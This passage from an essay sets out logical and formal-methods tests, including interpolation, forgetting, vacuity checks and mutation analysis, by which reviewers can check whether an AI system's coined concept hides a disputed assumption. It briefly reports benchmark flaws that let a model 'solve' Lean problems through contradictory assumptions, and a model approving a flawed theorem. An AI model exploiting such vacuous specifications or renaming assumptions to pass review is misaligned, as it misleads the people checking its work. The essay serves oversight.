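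Beth's theorem shows that Padoa's method can always succeed when no definition exists, provided the theory is in first-order logic, which generalises over things but not over properties. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, connects the theorem with supervenience, the idea that facts of one kind fix facts of another, as many philosophers think physical facts fix mental ones. Supervenience is attractive partly because it seems to tie mental facts to physical facts without reducing them. But if a first-order theory guarantees that the physical facts fix which things have some mental property, the theory also implies an explicit definition of that property in physical terms.

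### What the concept contributed to one conclusion

William Craig's interpolation theorem of 1957 concerns a single inference. Suppose that φ implies ψ, that φ uses the words P and Q, and that ψ uses Q and R. Then there is a statement α, the interpolant, that uses only the shared word Q, follows from φ, and implies ψ:

φ(P, Q) ⊨ α(Q) ⊨ ψ(Q, R)

*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example in which the premises are that there is a cat and that all cats are big and green. The conclusion is that some big thing is a cat or a dog. "Cat" and "big" occur in both the premises and the conclusion, while "green" occurs only in the premises and "dog" only in the conclusion. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the premises, implies the conclusion, and uses only the terms they share. One interpolant here is "there is a big cat", and another is "there is a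 cat, and all cats are big". Both leave out "green", which isn't needed to reach the conclusion. A reviewer would prefer the first because it asserts less and so needs less support.

The theorem can give a useless answer if the reviewer applies it to all the premises at once. When the premises already contain every word in the conclusion, the conclusion itself counts as an interpolant. Splitting the premises avoids this. Let A be the sentences that mention the introduced concept, R the remaining premises, and C the conclusion. If A and R together imply C, then A alone implies "if R then C". The concept doesn't occur in "if R then C", so it can't occur in the interpolant either. The interpolant is therefore a statement in base vocabulary that follows from A and, together with R, implies C, which makes it a statement of what the concept contributed.

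In version A, R is the simulation log, and the sentences about the concept are its definition and the bridging claim. The interpolant is again the disputed assumption, "every controller that passes the 500 runs is safe". Any other interpolant for this split is logically equivalent to it, so the AI system can't offer a weaker statement.

A reviewer can ask an AI system for this statement. They can then check, in base vocabulary, that it and the remaining premises yield the conclusion, and consider whether they believe it. If they have independent grounds for it, they can ignore the concept. If their only reason to believe it is that it follows from the sentences about basin coherence, they still have to judge those sentences. Ten Cate and Comer explain that one can construct an interpolant from a proof, so an AI system that has proved its conclusion in first-order logic should be able to supply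 one.

Interpolation also produces the definitions that Beth's theorem guarantees. The construction starts with two copies of the premises, one using the concept B and the other replacing it with a new symbol B′. If the premises determine which things are B, then the first copy together with "x is B" implies "if the second copy is true, x is B′". Neither B nor B′ occurs on both sides of this implication, so the interpolant contains neither and serves as the definition of B. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) uses a version of this construction for the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not".

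The theorem applies only to deductive arguments. Even for these, interpolants can fail to exist if we consider only situations with finitely many things, as ten Cate and Comer report.

### Forgetting a concept altogether

An interpolant is made for one conclusion, so a reviewer who expects to draw many might want a single statement that works for all of them. In 1994, the computer scientists Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter described in logic how to "forget" a relation, such as being a student, while keeping what a body of knowledge implies about everything else.

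For single statements, the method goes back to George Boole. It takes two copies of the premises, one with the unwanted statement replaced by "true" and the other with it replaced by "false", and joins them with "or". In version A, let P be "the controller passed the 500 runs", B "the controller is basin-coherent" and S "the controller is safe". The premises are "if P then B" and "if B then S".

- With B true, the first premise holds automatically and the second becomes S.
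- With B false, the first premise becomes "not P" and the second holds automatically.

Joining these gives "S or not P", which is another way of writing "if P then S". You can do this without knowing what B means.

Logicians call the result a uniform interpolant if it implies every conclusion in the remaining vocabulary that the original premises imply. Finding it can take a lot of computation. Each use of Boole's method doubles the number of copies of the premises, so forgetting 20 statements in a row produces 2^20 copies, just over a million, unless the premises can be simplified along the way.

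Sometimes no first-order statement captures everything that remains when a term is forgotten, that is, everything the original claims imply without using the term. Suppose an AI system analyses a plant's alarms with a coined term, "deep fault". It asserts that every alarm is a deep fault and that every deep fault has a cause that is itself a deep fault. Forgetting "deep fault" leaves "every alarm has a cause", "every alarm has a cause that has a cause", and so on. No finite number of these statements implies all the rest, because a chain of causes could always stop one step later. The coined term let the system put this endless list into two sentences. *Computing Strongest Necessary and Weakest Sufficient Conditions of First-Order* cites Lin and Reiter's general result that first-order logic cannot always express what remains after forgetting.

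The same difficulty affects description logics, the languages used to write ontologies such as SNOMED. In *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, Jung and Knorr (2025) list several reasons to forget terms, including reusing part of an ontology and explaining its consequences. They also report that many knowledge representation languages lack uniform interpolants, ordinary interpolants or both, and that interpolants are hard to compute in practice. A reviewer is therefore better off asking for the interpolant of the conclusion at hand. If the conclusion is that every alarm has a cause that has a cause, one sentence from the list is enough.

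### The theoretician's dilemma

Scientists have wondered why they should use theoretical terms at all if these terms only lead from some observations to others. The psychologist B. F. Skinner objected to explaining behaviour by inner states that nobody can observe. If an observable event determines the inner state, and the inner state determines the behaviour, then the event determines the behaviour, and a psychologist can study that relation directly. Hempel turned this line of thought into what he called the theoretician's dilemma:

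1. If the terms and principles of a theory serve their purpose, they are unnecessary, because laws that connect observations directly could replace them.
2. If they don't serve their purpose, they are surely unnecessary.
3. Either they serve their purpose or they don't.
4. Therefore they are unnecessary.

The first premise is easy to defend for a term with an explicit definition. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, since some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. The concept of specific gravity, which Hempel defines as weight divided by volume, gives a much better law: a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. Replacing "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume" gives an equally good law that covers the same solids and liquids without the term.

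For terms without definitions, Hempel relied on a 1953 theorem of Craig's that is separate from the interpolation theorem. Suppose a theory and some data imply a prediction. Then the theory alone implies "if these data, then this prediction", which contains no theoretical terms. The set of all such consequences therefore yields every deductive prediction that the theory does. Craig showed how to turn this set into a proper system of axioms, as long as one can mechanically recognise the theory's axioms, theoretical terms and valid steps of proof.

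The construction lists the theory's consequences in base vocabulary. For each n, it then takes as an axiom the nth consequence repeated n times and joined by "and". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, one can count the repetitions and look up that place in the list. The repetition makes the axioms recognisable without changing their meaning.

The new system always has infinitely many axioms, even when a few would have been enough. Hempel thought it would be unmanageable in practice and would suggest no new ideas to scientists. Craig agreed that his axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". His theorem establishes the first premise for deductive predictions, but the replacement is little more than a list of the results the theory was meant to organise.

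### Theoretical terms in inductive arguments

Hempel's further objection doesn't depend on convenience. In his example, a small theory states that white phosphorus smells like garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether. It also states that white phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and that anything with this ignition temperature bursts into flame in air above 30°C. The theory treats "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature of 30°C" as theoretical terms.

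This theory has no consequences about smells, solubility, burns and flames except logical truths, because whatever we observe, we can make the theory true by supposing that nothing is white phosphorus and nothing has that ignition temperature. Craig's method therefore gives a system that makes no empirical claims. But a chemist who finds a lump with all five symptoms can reasonably infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and then predict that it will catch fire in warm air. The first step is inductive, because the theory doesn't state that everything with the symptoms is white phosphorus.

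The theory doesn't imply the generalisation "things with all five symptoms usually catch fire in warm air", so Craig's system doesn't contain it. A critic who replies that the chemist needs only this generalisation, which mentions no phosphorus, would have to find separate evidence for it. I think Hempel's example shows a gap in the first premise of the dilemma. Reviewers face a similar problem. If the AI system offers several independent symptoms of basin coherence and infers that the controller probably has it, forgetting the concept may leave nothing, even though the argument was reasonable.

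Hempel was less impressed by another defence of theoretical terms, from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Braithwaite argued that if scientists had defined temperature completely by the readings of a mercury thermometer, they could not have extended the concept above mercury's boiling point or below its freezing point, so a theory can grow only if its terms lack such definitions. Hempel answered that scientists could have changed the definition, and that changing a definition is not a logical fault. He accepted the weaker point that leaving a term partly open encourages scientists to look for new connections. This may be a good reason for an AI system to leave a concept open during research, but it is a poor reason to leave one open in an argument that a plant is safe, because the operators need to know what they are accepting.

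### Proofs too long to write down

Even when a removable concept adds no assumption, the proof without it may be far too long for anyone to write, simply because defined terms have been replaced by their definitions. Suppose an argument has 20 definitions, where the first uses a base term twice and each later one uses the previously defined term twice. Fully expanding the last term then produces 2^20, or more than a million, occurrences of the base term.

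Boolos found a much more extreme case, which he published as "A Curious Inference" in 1987. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives its five premises:

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For every x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
3. For every n and x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. D(1).
5. For every x, if D(x) then D(sx).

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

We can read s as "the next number after", so ssss1 is 5 and the conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. By premises 4 and 5, 1 has the property, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and so on. The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). Premises 1 and 2 make f(1, x) equal to 2x. Premise 3 then makes f(2, x) equal to 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

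A first-order proof has to reach f(5, 5) by using premise 5 over and over. Boolos estimated that any such proof, in a standard system, would contain at least f(4, 4) symbols. That is more than the number of atoms in the universe, so no computer could store the proof, let alone check it.

The short proof introduces concepts that appear in neither the premises nor the conclusion. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains sx. Call something a number if it belongs to every inductive set. Call n good if f(n, x) is a number whenever x is. The proof then goes:

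1. By premises 4 and 5, the things with D form an inductive set. So every number has D.
2. 1 is good. By premise 1, f(1, 1) is s1, which is a number. By premise 2, if f(1, x) is a number, so is f(1, sx), which is two steps further on.
3. If n is good, so is sn. By premise 1, f(sn, 1) is s1, which is a number. If f(sn, x) is a number, then f(n, f(sn, x)) is one too, because n is good, and by premise 3 this is f(sn, sx).
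4. Using step 3 four times, we get from 1 to the result that 5 is good. Since 5 is a number, f(5, 5) is a number, and by step 1 it has D.

This proof is second-order because "belongs to every inductive set" generalises over sets. Ketland notes that the whole proof fits on less than a page without abbreviations. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has also checked it, quickly verifying each of the fourteen lemmas in *Boolos Curious Inference*.

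In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues tested how much of this proof depends on having the concepts. They gave Boolos's problem to programs that search for higher-order proofs, which could not solve it unaided. The researchers then added two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the relation that holds between x and y when f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. With these, E found a proof of 45 inferences in 13.8 seconds, and two other programs, Leo-III and Zipperposition, succeeded in under four minutes. The programs found the intermediate results themselves. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E took 0.3 seconds.

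Because the definitions added no assumptions, this is good evidence that concepts can make it possible to find a proof without affecting whether its conclusion is true. The evidence comes from only one problem, though, and the researchers already knew Boolos's proof when they chose the definitions. Someone facing an unsolved problem has to find the useful concepts among many useless ones.

The same thing can happen, less dramatically, with ordinary inferences. Suppose there are 100 people in a room and 99 houses in a street, and each person lives in exactly one of the houses. We can see at once, by comparing the numbers, that at least two people share a house. Ketland shows that we can state the premises without numbers, by writing "there are a first person, a second person, and so on, all different", but he estimates that the shortest first-order proof would then probably need more than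 100 million symbols. On his desktop computer, a theorem prover took about 21 minutes to prove a version of the same principle for the number 7.

Kurt Gödel had shown in 1936 that moving from one level of arithmetic to the next, which allows sets of the previous level's objects, shortens infinitely many proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance. The higher level also proves new results, but a system can shorten proofs without doing so. Ketland's example is ACA0, which extends ordinary first-order arithmetic to include sets of numbers. The extension is conservative, meaning that it proves no new statements about numbers alone, yet some of its proofs are vastly shorter than any proofs of the same statements in the original system.

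### Needed in principle and needed in practice

A concept is needed in principle if it is load-bearing, and needed in practice if nobody could find, write or check the argument without it. The deletion test shows only whether a concept is needed in principle. In Boolos's inference, "number" and "good" would count as decorative under this test, because the conclusion follows from five premises that mention neither. That is correct by the definition of "decorative", but a reviewer who crossed out both concepts would have no way to see that the conclusion follows.

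Ketland uses this to argue against nominalists, who deny that numbers and sets exist. Some of them defend the use of mathematics in science by arguing that anything it proves about the physical world could also be proved without it. Ketland objects that for inferences like these, nobody could ever carry out the proof without mathematics. A nominalist therefore has no acceptable reason to think the inferences are valid, even though they are.

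A reviewer is in a better position than the nominalist because they don't object in principle to coined concepts. They need only a reason to believe that the concept adds no new conclusions in the base vocabulary. The shape of an explicit definition in normal form provides that reason, so the reviewer can rely on the short proof without unfolding it. Boolos's second-order definitions need a different justification. Second-order proofs preserve truth, so the short proof shows that the conclusion holds in every situation where the premises do. By Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem, a first-order proof must then exist, although nobody will ever see it.

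The AI system may claim that its argument would be impossibly long without basin coherence. The reviewer can accept that as a reason to keep the term and still ask for a conservative definition and an interpolant for the conclusion. The claim would be false in version C, because the unfolded proof had three lines. It would be irrelevant in version A, because the disputed assumption can be stated in one sentence, using words the operators already know.

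## What does a familiar or weaker substitute show?

In the substitution test, a reviewer replaces the coined concept with another and checks which premises and conclusions still hold. The reviewer can do this even when an AI system cannot supply an interpolant, or when the argument is inductive and interpolation does not apply. The substitute can be a weaker concept, which applies to everything the original applies to and perhaps more. It can also be a familiar proxy, a concept the reviewer already has that seems to cover much the same cases.

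### How weakening moves the burden of proof

The controller argument needs two premises, that the controller has basin coherence and that everything with basin coherence is safe. Let B be basin coherence and W a weaker concept, so that everything that has B also has W.

- "The controller is W" follows from "the controller is B", so it is at least as easy to establish.
- "Everything W is safe" implies "everything B is safe", so it is at least as hard to establish.

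If W is true of everything, the controller trivially has it, but the bridging claim becomes "everything is safe", which a single unsafe controller refutes. If W is true of nothing, the bridging claim is trivially true, but the controller can't have W. For both premises to be true, W must be broad enough to include this controller and narrow enough to exclude every unsafe one. If W is a coined word with no fixed meaning, an author can seem to meet this requirement by reading it broadly in the premise that the controller has W and narrowly in the bridging claim.

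Programmers face the same trade-off when they write specifications. A precondition states which inputs a specification covers, and a postcondition states what the program guarantees for them. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification for it that passed a verifier without errors. But the precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+", and the postcondition allowed a lowercase letter to become any capital letter. Fixing the specification requires a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition, and both changes make it harder to satisfy.

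### Searching for the weakest substitute

To find out how much of a concept's strength an argument needs, the reviewer can list substitutes in base vocabulary, from weak to strong. For each one, they ask whether the evidence shows that the controller has it, and whether they have grounds to believe that everything that has it is safe. They take the weakest substitute for which both answers are yes.

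Those grounds have to be independent of the conclusion. Otherwise the search always ends at "safe", the weakest concept that makes the bridging claim true. But the AI system was supposed to show that the controller is safe.

In version C, basin coherence meant that every adjustment at least halves the gap between the chlorine level and its target. Suppose an engineer finds that the proof of the accepted theorem works for any controller whose adjustments shrink the gap by at least a tenth. The weaker condition then supports the same conclusion, so the operators can accept a software update that makes the controller slower, within that limit, without losing the guarantee.

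If every weaker substitute fails and the original passes, the argument needs the concept at full strength, at least given what the reviewer now knows. A better theorem might later show that a weaker concept is enough.

Sometimes no substitute passes, because the evidence supports only substitutes too weak to give the reviewer grounds to connect them with safety. The argument then lacks a premise linking the strongest property the evidence supports to the weakest one the reviewer would accept as a guarantee. Version A has this gap, which we can quantify.

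### What 500 clean runs support

The operators care about what the controller will do next, so a natural substitute for basin coherence is a low failure rate on disturbances drawn the same way.

The 95 percent upper bound on that rate is the p at which 500 clean runs would have a probability of only 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.00597.

The substitute "has a failure rate below 0.6 percent on such disturbances" therefore has good support. It implies, without mentioning basin coherence, that the controller will probably handle more than 99.4 percent of disturbances drawn the same way. Even so, at a plant with 100 such disturbances a year, a controller with a 0.6 percent failure rate would fail at least once in about 45 percent of years.

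We can also weaken the evidence. If the controller had failed in five of the 500 runs, the bound would be about 2.1 percent, so an operator who could accept a 3 percent failure rate would not need a perfect record.

More runs would lower the bound, to 0.1 percent after 2,995 clean runs and to about 0.0003 percent after a million. But suppose that 2 percent of the disturbances at the real plant are of kinds the simulator never draws, and that we assume nothing about how the controller handles them. The controller's overall failure rate could then be as high as 2.6 percent, and no number of further simulator runs could bring that bound below 2 percent.

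The AI system had concluded that the controller would also cope with those kinds. "Basin coherence" accounted for the difference between that conclusion and the one about 99.4 percent.

### Replacing part of a specification

Engineers have automated several forms of substitution. One of the oldest comes from model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and checks whether a specification holds. The specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in a system where nobody sends a request. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, and they may mistake it for a test of the grants.

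Beer and colleagues described a way to detect vacuous passes in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a richer specification language in 1999. In the simplest version of the method, the program replaces one part of the specification with "true" and checks the system again, then does the same with "false". If the verdict never changes, that part did not affect it. In the system without requests, the program can replace "a grant" with something impossible. "Every request is eventually followed by something impossible" still passes, so the original check gave no information about grants.

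This takes at most about the time of an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the specification, according to *LASA* (2025), which applies the idea to security properties that language models write for computer chips. The problem gets harder when the part in question occurs more than once. For one common specification language, it is then co-NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula of propositional logic is valid. A coined concept nearly always occurs more than once in an argument, since it has to appear in both the claim about the controller and the bridging claim.

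Replacing a part with "true" and "false" can also mislead. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) finds that this method works well in propositional logic but not for some statements about time. One example is "either the alarm is certain to sound in the next minute, or it is certain not to". Replacing "the alarm sounds" with "true" makes the first half hold, and replacing it with "false" makes the second half hold. In a plant where the original statement holds, neither replacement changes the verdict, so the alarm seems irrelevant. Yet the statement would be false at a plant where the alarm might or might not sound. A reviewer who tries only the two extreme substitutes for a concept can make the same mistake, so it is worth also trying one that some controllers have and others lack.

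Even a correct vacuity report may not matter much. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that engineers find many of these reports highly informative but others meaningless. Researchers checked more than 200 requirements for ten car components made by Bosch. They found one vacuous case in one component and none in eight others, and the program could not handle the tenth.

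The method has become more useful now that language models translate mathematics into Lean in bulk. A theorem can pass Lean's check just because its assumptions contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, test for this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and running the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. They began doing this after a language model approved a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals and a later look at the proof showed that two of the theorem's assumptions could not both hold.

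Of 471 statements about special functions, the full method accepted 105, of which five were wrong. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. The full method also includes a numerical check and two checks by language models, so the vacuity check may account for little of the improvement. The vacuity check also flagged 45 percent of the correct statements.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test theorem-proving models. The checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these collections, with about 10,000 problems. In 398 cases, the checks proved that something was wrong, for example that a theorem had a counterexample or assumptions that nothing could satisfy. One problem was about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its formal version required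 that no smaller number be a period, which contradicted something Lean could prove automatically, so a model could "solve" the problem without doing any mathematics.

### Altering a definition and rechecking the proof

A reviewer can also keep the argument the same and change the concept's definition. If the proofs still hold, they did not depend on the detail that changed.

Software testers have long used a similar method, introducing small faults, called mutations, into a program to check whether the tests detect them. *Mutation Analysis for Coq* (Celik, Palmskog and colleagues, 2019) applies this to Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. The paper's tool alters one definition at a time, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or swapping the two outcomes of an if-then-else, and then rechecks every proof that the change could affect. The altered version, or mutant, is "killed" if any proof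 fails and "live" if they all pass.

One example is a definition of "update", which changes a single entry in a table and leaves the others alone. The mutated version leaves that entry alone and overwrites all the others. One theorem about the original is that if an entry already has the value v, updating it to v doesn't change that entry. This is still true of the mutant, so the theorem captures very little of what "update" means. Another theorem is that updating one entry doesn't affect a different one. Its proof fails for the mutant, so this theorem does detect the change.

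Across 12 projects, the tool produced 5,219 mutants and killed 4,858. The researchers inspected 74 of the live ones. In 33 cases the theorems left out some situations the definition applied to, in 30 there was no theorem about the definition, and in 11 the change made no real difference. One live mutant changed how a library for computer arithmetic adds infinities, which no theorem covered. Another made a sorting program much slower on long lists but kept its output correct, and it survived because the theorems concerned only the output.

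The live mutants are easier to interpret than the dead ones. Coq proofs are often so brittle that a harmless change to a definition can break them, so a failed proof does not show that the theorem is false of the new definition. Similarly, if a reviewer changes "all 500 runs" to "most of the 500 runs" and the AI system's defence of its bridging claim reads just as well, the defence did not depend on the perfect record. If the defence no longer makes sense, it may only need rewording.

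More recent tools mostly keep the specification fixed and alter the program. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a program that should return every item two lists share. Its specification required only that every returned item be in both lists. A mutant that always returned an empty list passed, because it never returned a wrong item. The researchers applied their tool to 794 programs, examined 284 live mutants by hand and found five weak specifications. They also describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, which strengthens the specification to see whether the program still meets it. That approach revealed two faults in 14 programs.

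*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a much stricter set of specifications, written in Lean for real software repairs. The verifier rejected 8,613 of 8,637 mutants. This is good evidence that the specifications constrain these programs tightly, but it is not evidence that they describe what users wanted.

### Weakening assumptions automatically

After proving a theorem, mathematicians often try to weaken its assumptions so that it applies to more things. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) shows how this works in Lean. The original theorem is about a vector space, a collection of arrows that we can add together and multiply by numbers. Its proof never divides by a number, so the assumption that we can divide looks unnecessary. If we drop it and keep everything else as general as possible, the proof fails at its first step, which relies on being able to multiply by two numbers in either order and get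 the same result. Assuming that the order doesn't matter repairs that step, but the last step still fails. The original proof works again if we also assume that multiplying a nonzero arrow by a nonzero number never gives zero.

The result is a substitute for "vector space" that contains only what this proof needs. Someone who had never heard of vector spaces could have found it by looking at where Lean reported errors.

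Best (2022) automated the search in *Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses*. One of his examples is a theorem about inverses in an ordered commutative group, a structure whose members can be combined in either order and ranked by size, and where any combination can be undone. For each fact that the proof relies on, the program finds the weakest structure in Lean's library that supports it. One fact requires that operations can be undone, and another that their order doesn't matter. The program then searches for a structure with both properties and finds the commutative group, which has no ranking, so the proof doesn't need the ranking.

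The library contained about 80,000 definitions and theorems at the time, and a single pass produced 2,877 suggestions. Some were false alarms or not very useful. Tsyrklevich (2025), in *Elab to generalize type classes for theorems*, wrote a similar program for the current version of Lean and got similarly mixed results. Some suggestions were of little use because everything around the lemma needed the stronger concept. Reservoir's *AutoGeneralization* describes a tool that repeats the process until no assumption can be weakened further, and Lean checks each result. For systems that mix software with physical motion, *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2023) labels each part of a proved formula by whether it must be kept, can be generalised or can be removed.

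All these methods find what a given proof needs, which may be more than the theorem needs. Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers (2025), in *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements*, illustrate the difference with the theorem that the square root of 17 is irrational. Their program finds that the usual proof relies only on 17 being prime, so the same proof works for every prime.

The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational relies on the fact that every odd number is one less than a multiple of 2. A simple program would generalize the proof by replacing 2 with n and adding the condition that every number that isn't a multiple of n is one less than a multiple of n. Only 2 satisfies this condition among numbers above 1, even though the condition looks weaker than "n is 2". An AI system could likewise replace "this controller" with a long general description that only this controller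 fits, so the reviewer should ask for a second example that fits it.

The proof uses the condition to show that if a² is a multiple of n, then so is a. That holds for every n with no square factor above 1. This weaker condition covers more numbers, but it excludes 12, whose square root is also irrational. A different proof, which counts how often a prime divides each side of an equation, covers every number that isn't a perfect square. So the weakest substitute depends on the proof, and failing to weaken a concept in one argument does not show that the conclusion needs it.

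The program also treats each occurrence of a number separately. When given a proof that √17 + 17 is irrational, it finds that the first 17 has to be prime and the second can be any whole number. This is the automated counterpart of giving each occurrence of a coined name its own symbol.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reviewers judging whether a Lean theorem states what its author intended. The reviewer can drop or weaken an assumption, or swap a definition for an approved alternative. The tool then reruns the original proof, tries nine automatic provers, and looks for a counterexample.

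Their main example is a function that moves a number into the range between a lower and an upper limit, as a controller might with a dose of chlorine. One theorem states that the result never exceeds the upper limit, assuming the lower limit isn't above the upper. When the reviewer drops this assumption, the tool finds a counterexample in which the lower limit is 1, the upper limit is 0, and the function returns 1. The companion theorem, that the result never falls below the lower limit, makes the same assumption, but its original proof works without it, so the assumption is unnecessary. If the original proof fails and the tool finds neither a new proof nor a counterexample, it warns the reviewer that the assumption may still be unnecessary.

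Che and colleagues tried a fixed set of these checks on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the original mathematics. The checks for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly. Including the check for unnecessary assumptions raised the total to 85, ten of them wrongly. But the checks caught only 5 to 8 percent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which a reviewer can discover only by comparing them with the original text. I expect the same of coined concepts. If a substitution exposes a fault, the fault is usually real, but finding no fault is only weak evidence that the concept has the meaning the argument depends on.

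### Choosing a familiar proxy

Unlike a weaker concept, a familiar proxy tests whether the argument needed anything new. For basin coherence, the obvious proxy is "passed its simulation tests". If the premises are still credible with the proxy in place and the same conclusion follows, the argument didn't need the new concept to reach that conclusion, though the concept may still be useful for something else. Readers can use the same substitution to catch AI-written papers that rename known methods.

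If the argument fails with the substitute, the concept may be needed, or the substitute may be a bad one. For example, someone who doubts that negative numbers are needed might test the ordinary arithmetic identity n − m + m = n using only 0, 1, 2 and so on. The identity fails for Lean's natural numbers because subtraction there stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. But it still holds whenever m is no greater than n. If the argument never subtracts a larger number from a smaller one, adding that condition makes the substitute good enough.

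A reviewer can draw different conclusions from a substitute depending on whether it is broader or narrower than the concept it replaces. A broader substitute applies to everything the concept does and more, while a narrower one applies to only some of those things.

| Proxy | Finding about the proxy | What follows for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Broader | The controller lacks it | The controller lacks the concept |
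| Broader | Everything that has it is safe | Everything that has the concept is safe |
| Narrower | The controller has it | The controller has the concept |
| Narrower | Something that has it is unsafe | Something that has the concept is unsafe |

Other findings are inconclusive because the proxy and the original concept may not apply to the same cases. If a controller that passed its simulation tests floods the plant with chlorine, this counts against basin coherence only if every controller that passes is basin-coherent. The reviewer can ask the AI system for a basin-coherent controller that fails the tests, and for one that passes them but isn't basin-coherent. If the system can't produce either, the reviewer has some reason to think that the two concepts apply to the same controllers.

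A reviewer can check a good proxy without help from the AI system, and the proxy should agree with the concept on the examples the system has already given. It also must not assume the conclusion. "Reliable" would be a poor substitute for basin coherence, because an operator who accepted that the controller was reliable would already have accepted most of what was in dispute. Even substituting a close equivalent can require an argument. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe two definitions of a "perfect set" in Lean that mathematicians treat as interchangeable on paper, but anyone who swaps one for the other in a formal proof must first prove them equivalent.

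For an inductive argument such as version D, the reviewer should compare the concept with the proxy on the same cases. Suppose engineers test 60 controllers on new disturbances, and all 60 have passed their simulation tests (the proxy). Of the 40 with high readings for basin coherence, 38 stay within limits. If only 12 of the 20 with low readings do, the readings help predict which controllers will fail despite passing the simulation tests. If 19 of the 20 do, the readings add nothing to the proxy.

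One substitute is rarely enough, because a single failure may only mean that the substitute was badly chosen. If "passed its simulation tests", "reacts slowly" and "has a wide safety margin" all fail to support the conclusion, and for different reasons, the concept is more likely to refer to something the reviewer had no word for. If two of them do support it, the argument may need only what those two have in common.

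Trying many proxies against the same data creates the opposite risk, because one may match by chance and lead the reviewer to wrongly dismiss the concept. If each of 20 irrelevant proxies has an independent 5 percent chance of matching the controllers' record as well as basin coherence does, the chance that at least one will is about 64 percent. The reviewer should choose the proxies before seeing how the controllers performed, or test the matching proxy on controllers that weren't used to select it.

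## How can a reviewer tell that a concept only renames a disputed assumption?

A coined concept can merely rename the disputed assumption even if the argument fails with every substitute a reviewer tries. Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* contains a famous case. The chief physician asks a candidate for the medical profession why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that opium contains a dormitive virtue, a power whose nature is to put the senses to sleep, and the chorus declares him worthy to join the profession. Hutchison, in *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies*, connects the joke with a late medieval doctrine of qualities and with the objections that Molière's contemporaries had to it.

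If a reviewer replaces the name with its definition, the answer becomes "opium makes people sleep because it contains something that makes people sleep". This has some content, since it implies that the opium is responsible and not, say, the dark bedroom. But the doctors already believed that, so the answer explains nothing to them.

The phrase "dormitive virtue" can do more harm when someone doubts that the drug works, which nobody in the scene does. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether an untried syrup will make a patient sleep. The seller argues that it will, because it has a dormitive virtue and anything with a dormitive virtue makes people sleep. The argument is valid, and the second premise is true by definition. But by the same definition, the first premise, that the syrup has a dormitive virtue, just means that it makes people sleep, which is what the doctor was asking.

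### Begging the question

Philosophers call the flaw in the seller's argument begging the question. An argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept. The CAUL OER Collective gives a simple example: the sky is blue and the grass is green, therefore the sky is blue. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but it could not persuade anyone who was unsure whether the sky is blue.

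The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes two less obvious forms of begging the question. In one, the premise restates the conclusion in different words. The logician Richard Whately gives the example of arguing that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone should be perfectly free to express their sentiments. In the other, the premise uses a word that the two sides disagree about applying. Everyone may agree that murder is wrong, but someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder has assumed the disputed point, that capital punishment is murder.

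A coined word can produce either form. In version A of the water-plant argument, the bridging claim repeats the disputed assumption. But the AI system could instead define a basin-coherent controller as one that keeps chlorine within limits under every disturbance, simulated or not. The premise that basin-coherent controllers are safe would then be true by definition, so a reviewer who checked only that premise would find no fault. The disputed assumption would now be in the claim that 500 clean runs show the controller is basin-coherent.

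According to the encyclopedia, begging the question is an epistemic fault, not a logical one, so checking the logic will not reveal it. Asking whether the premises contain the conclusion isn't enough either, because the premises of every valid argument jointly guarantee its conclusion. Version C's premises guarantee that the controller is safe up to a stated size of disturbance, but an operator who doubts this can have an engineer check the mathematical condition and can look up the theorem, without already having an opinion about whether the controller is safe. Whether an argument begs the question also depends on its audience. An operator who already trusts the simulator to predict new kinds of disturbance will see no gap in version A.

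### Favourable names

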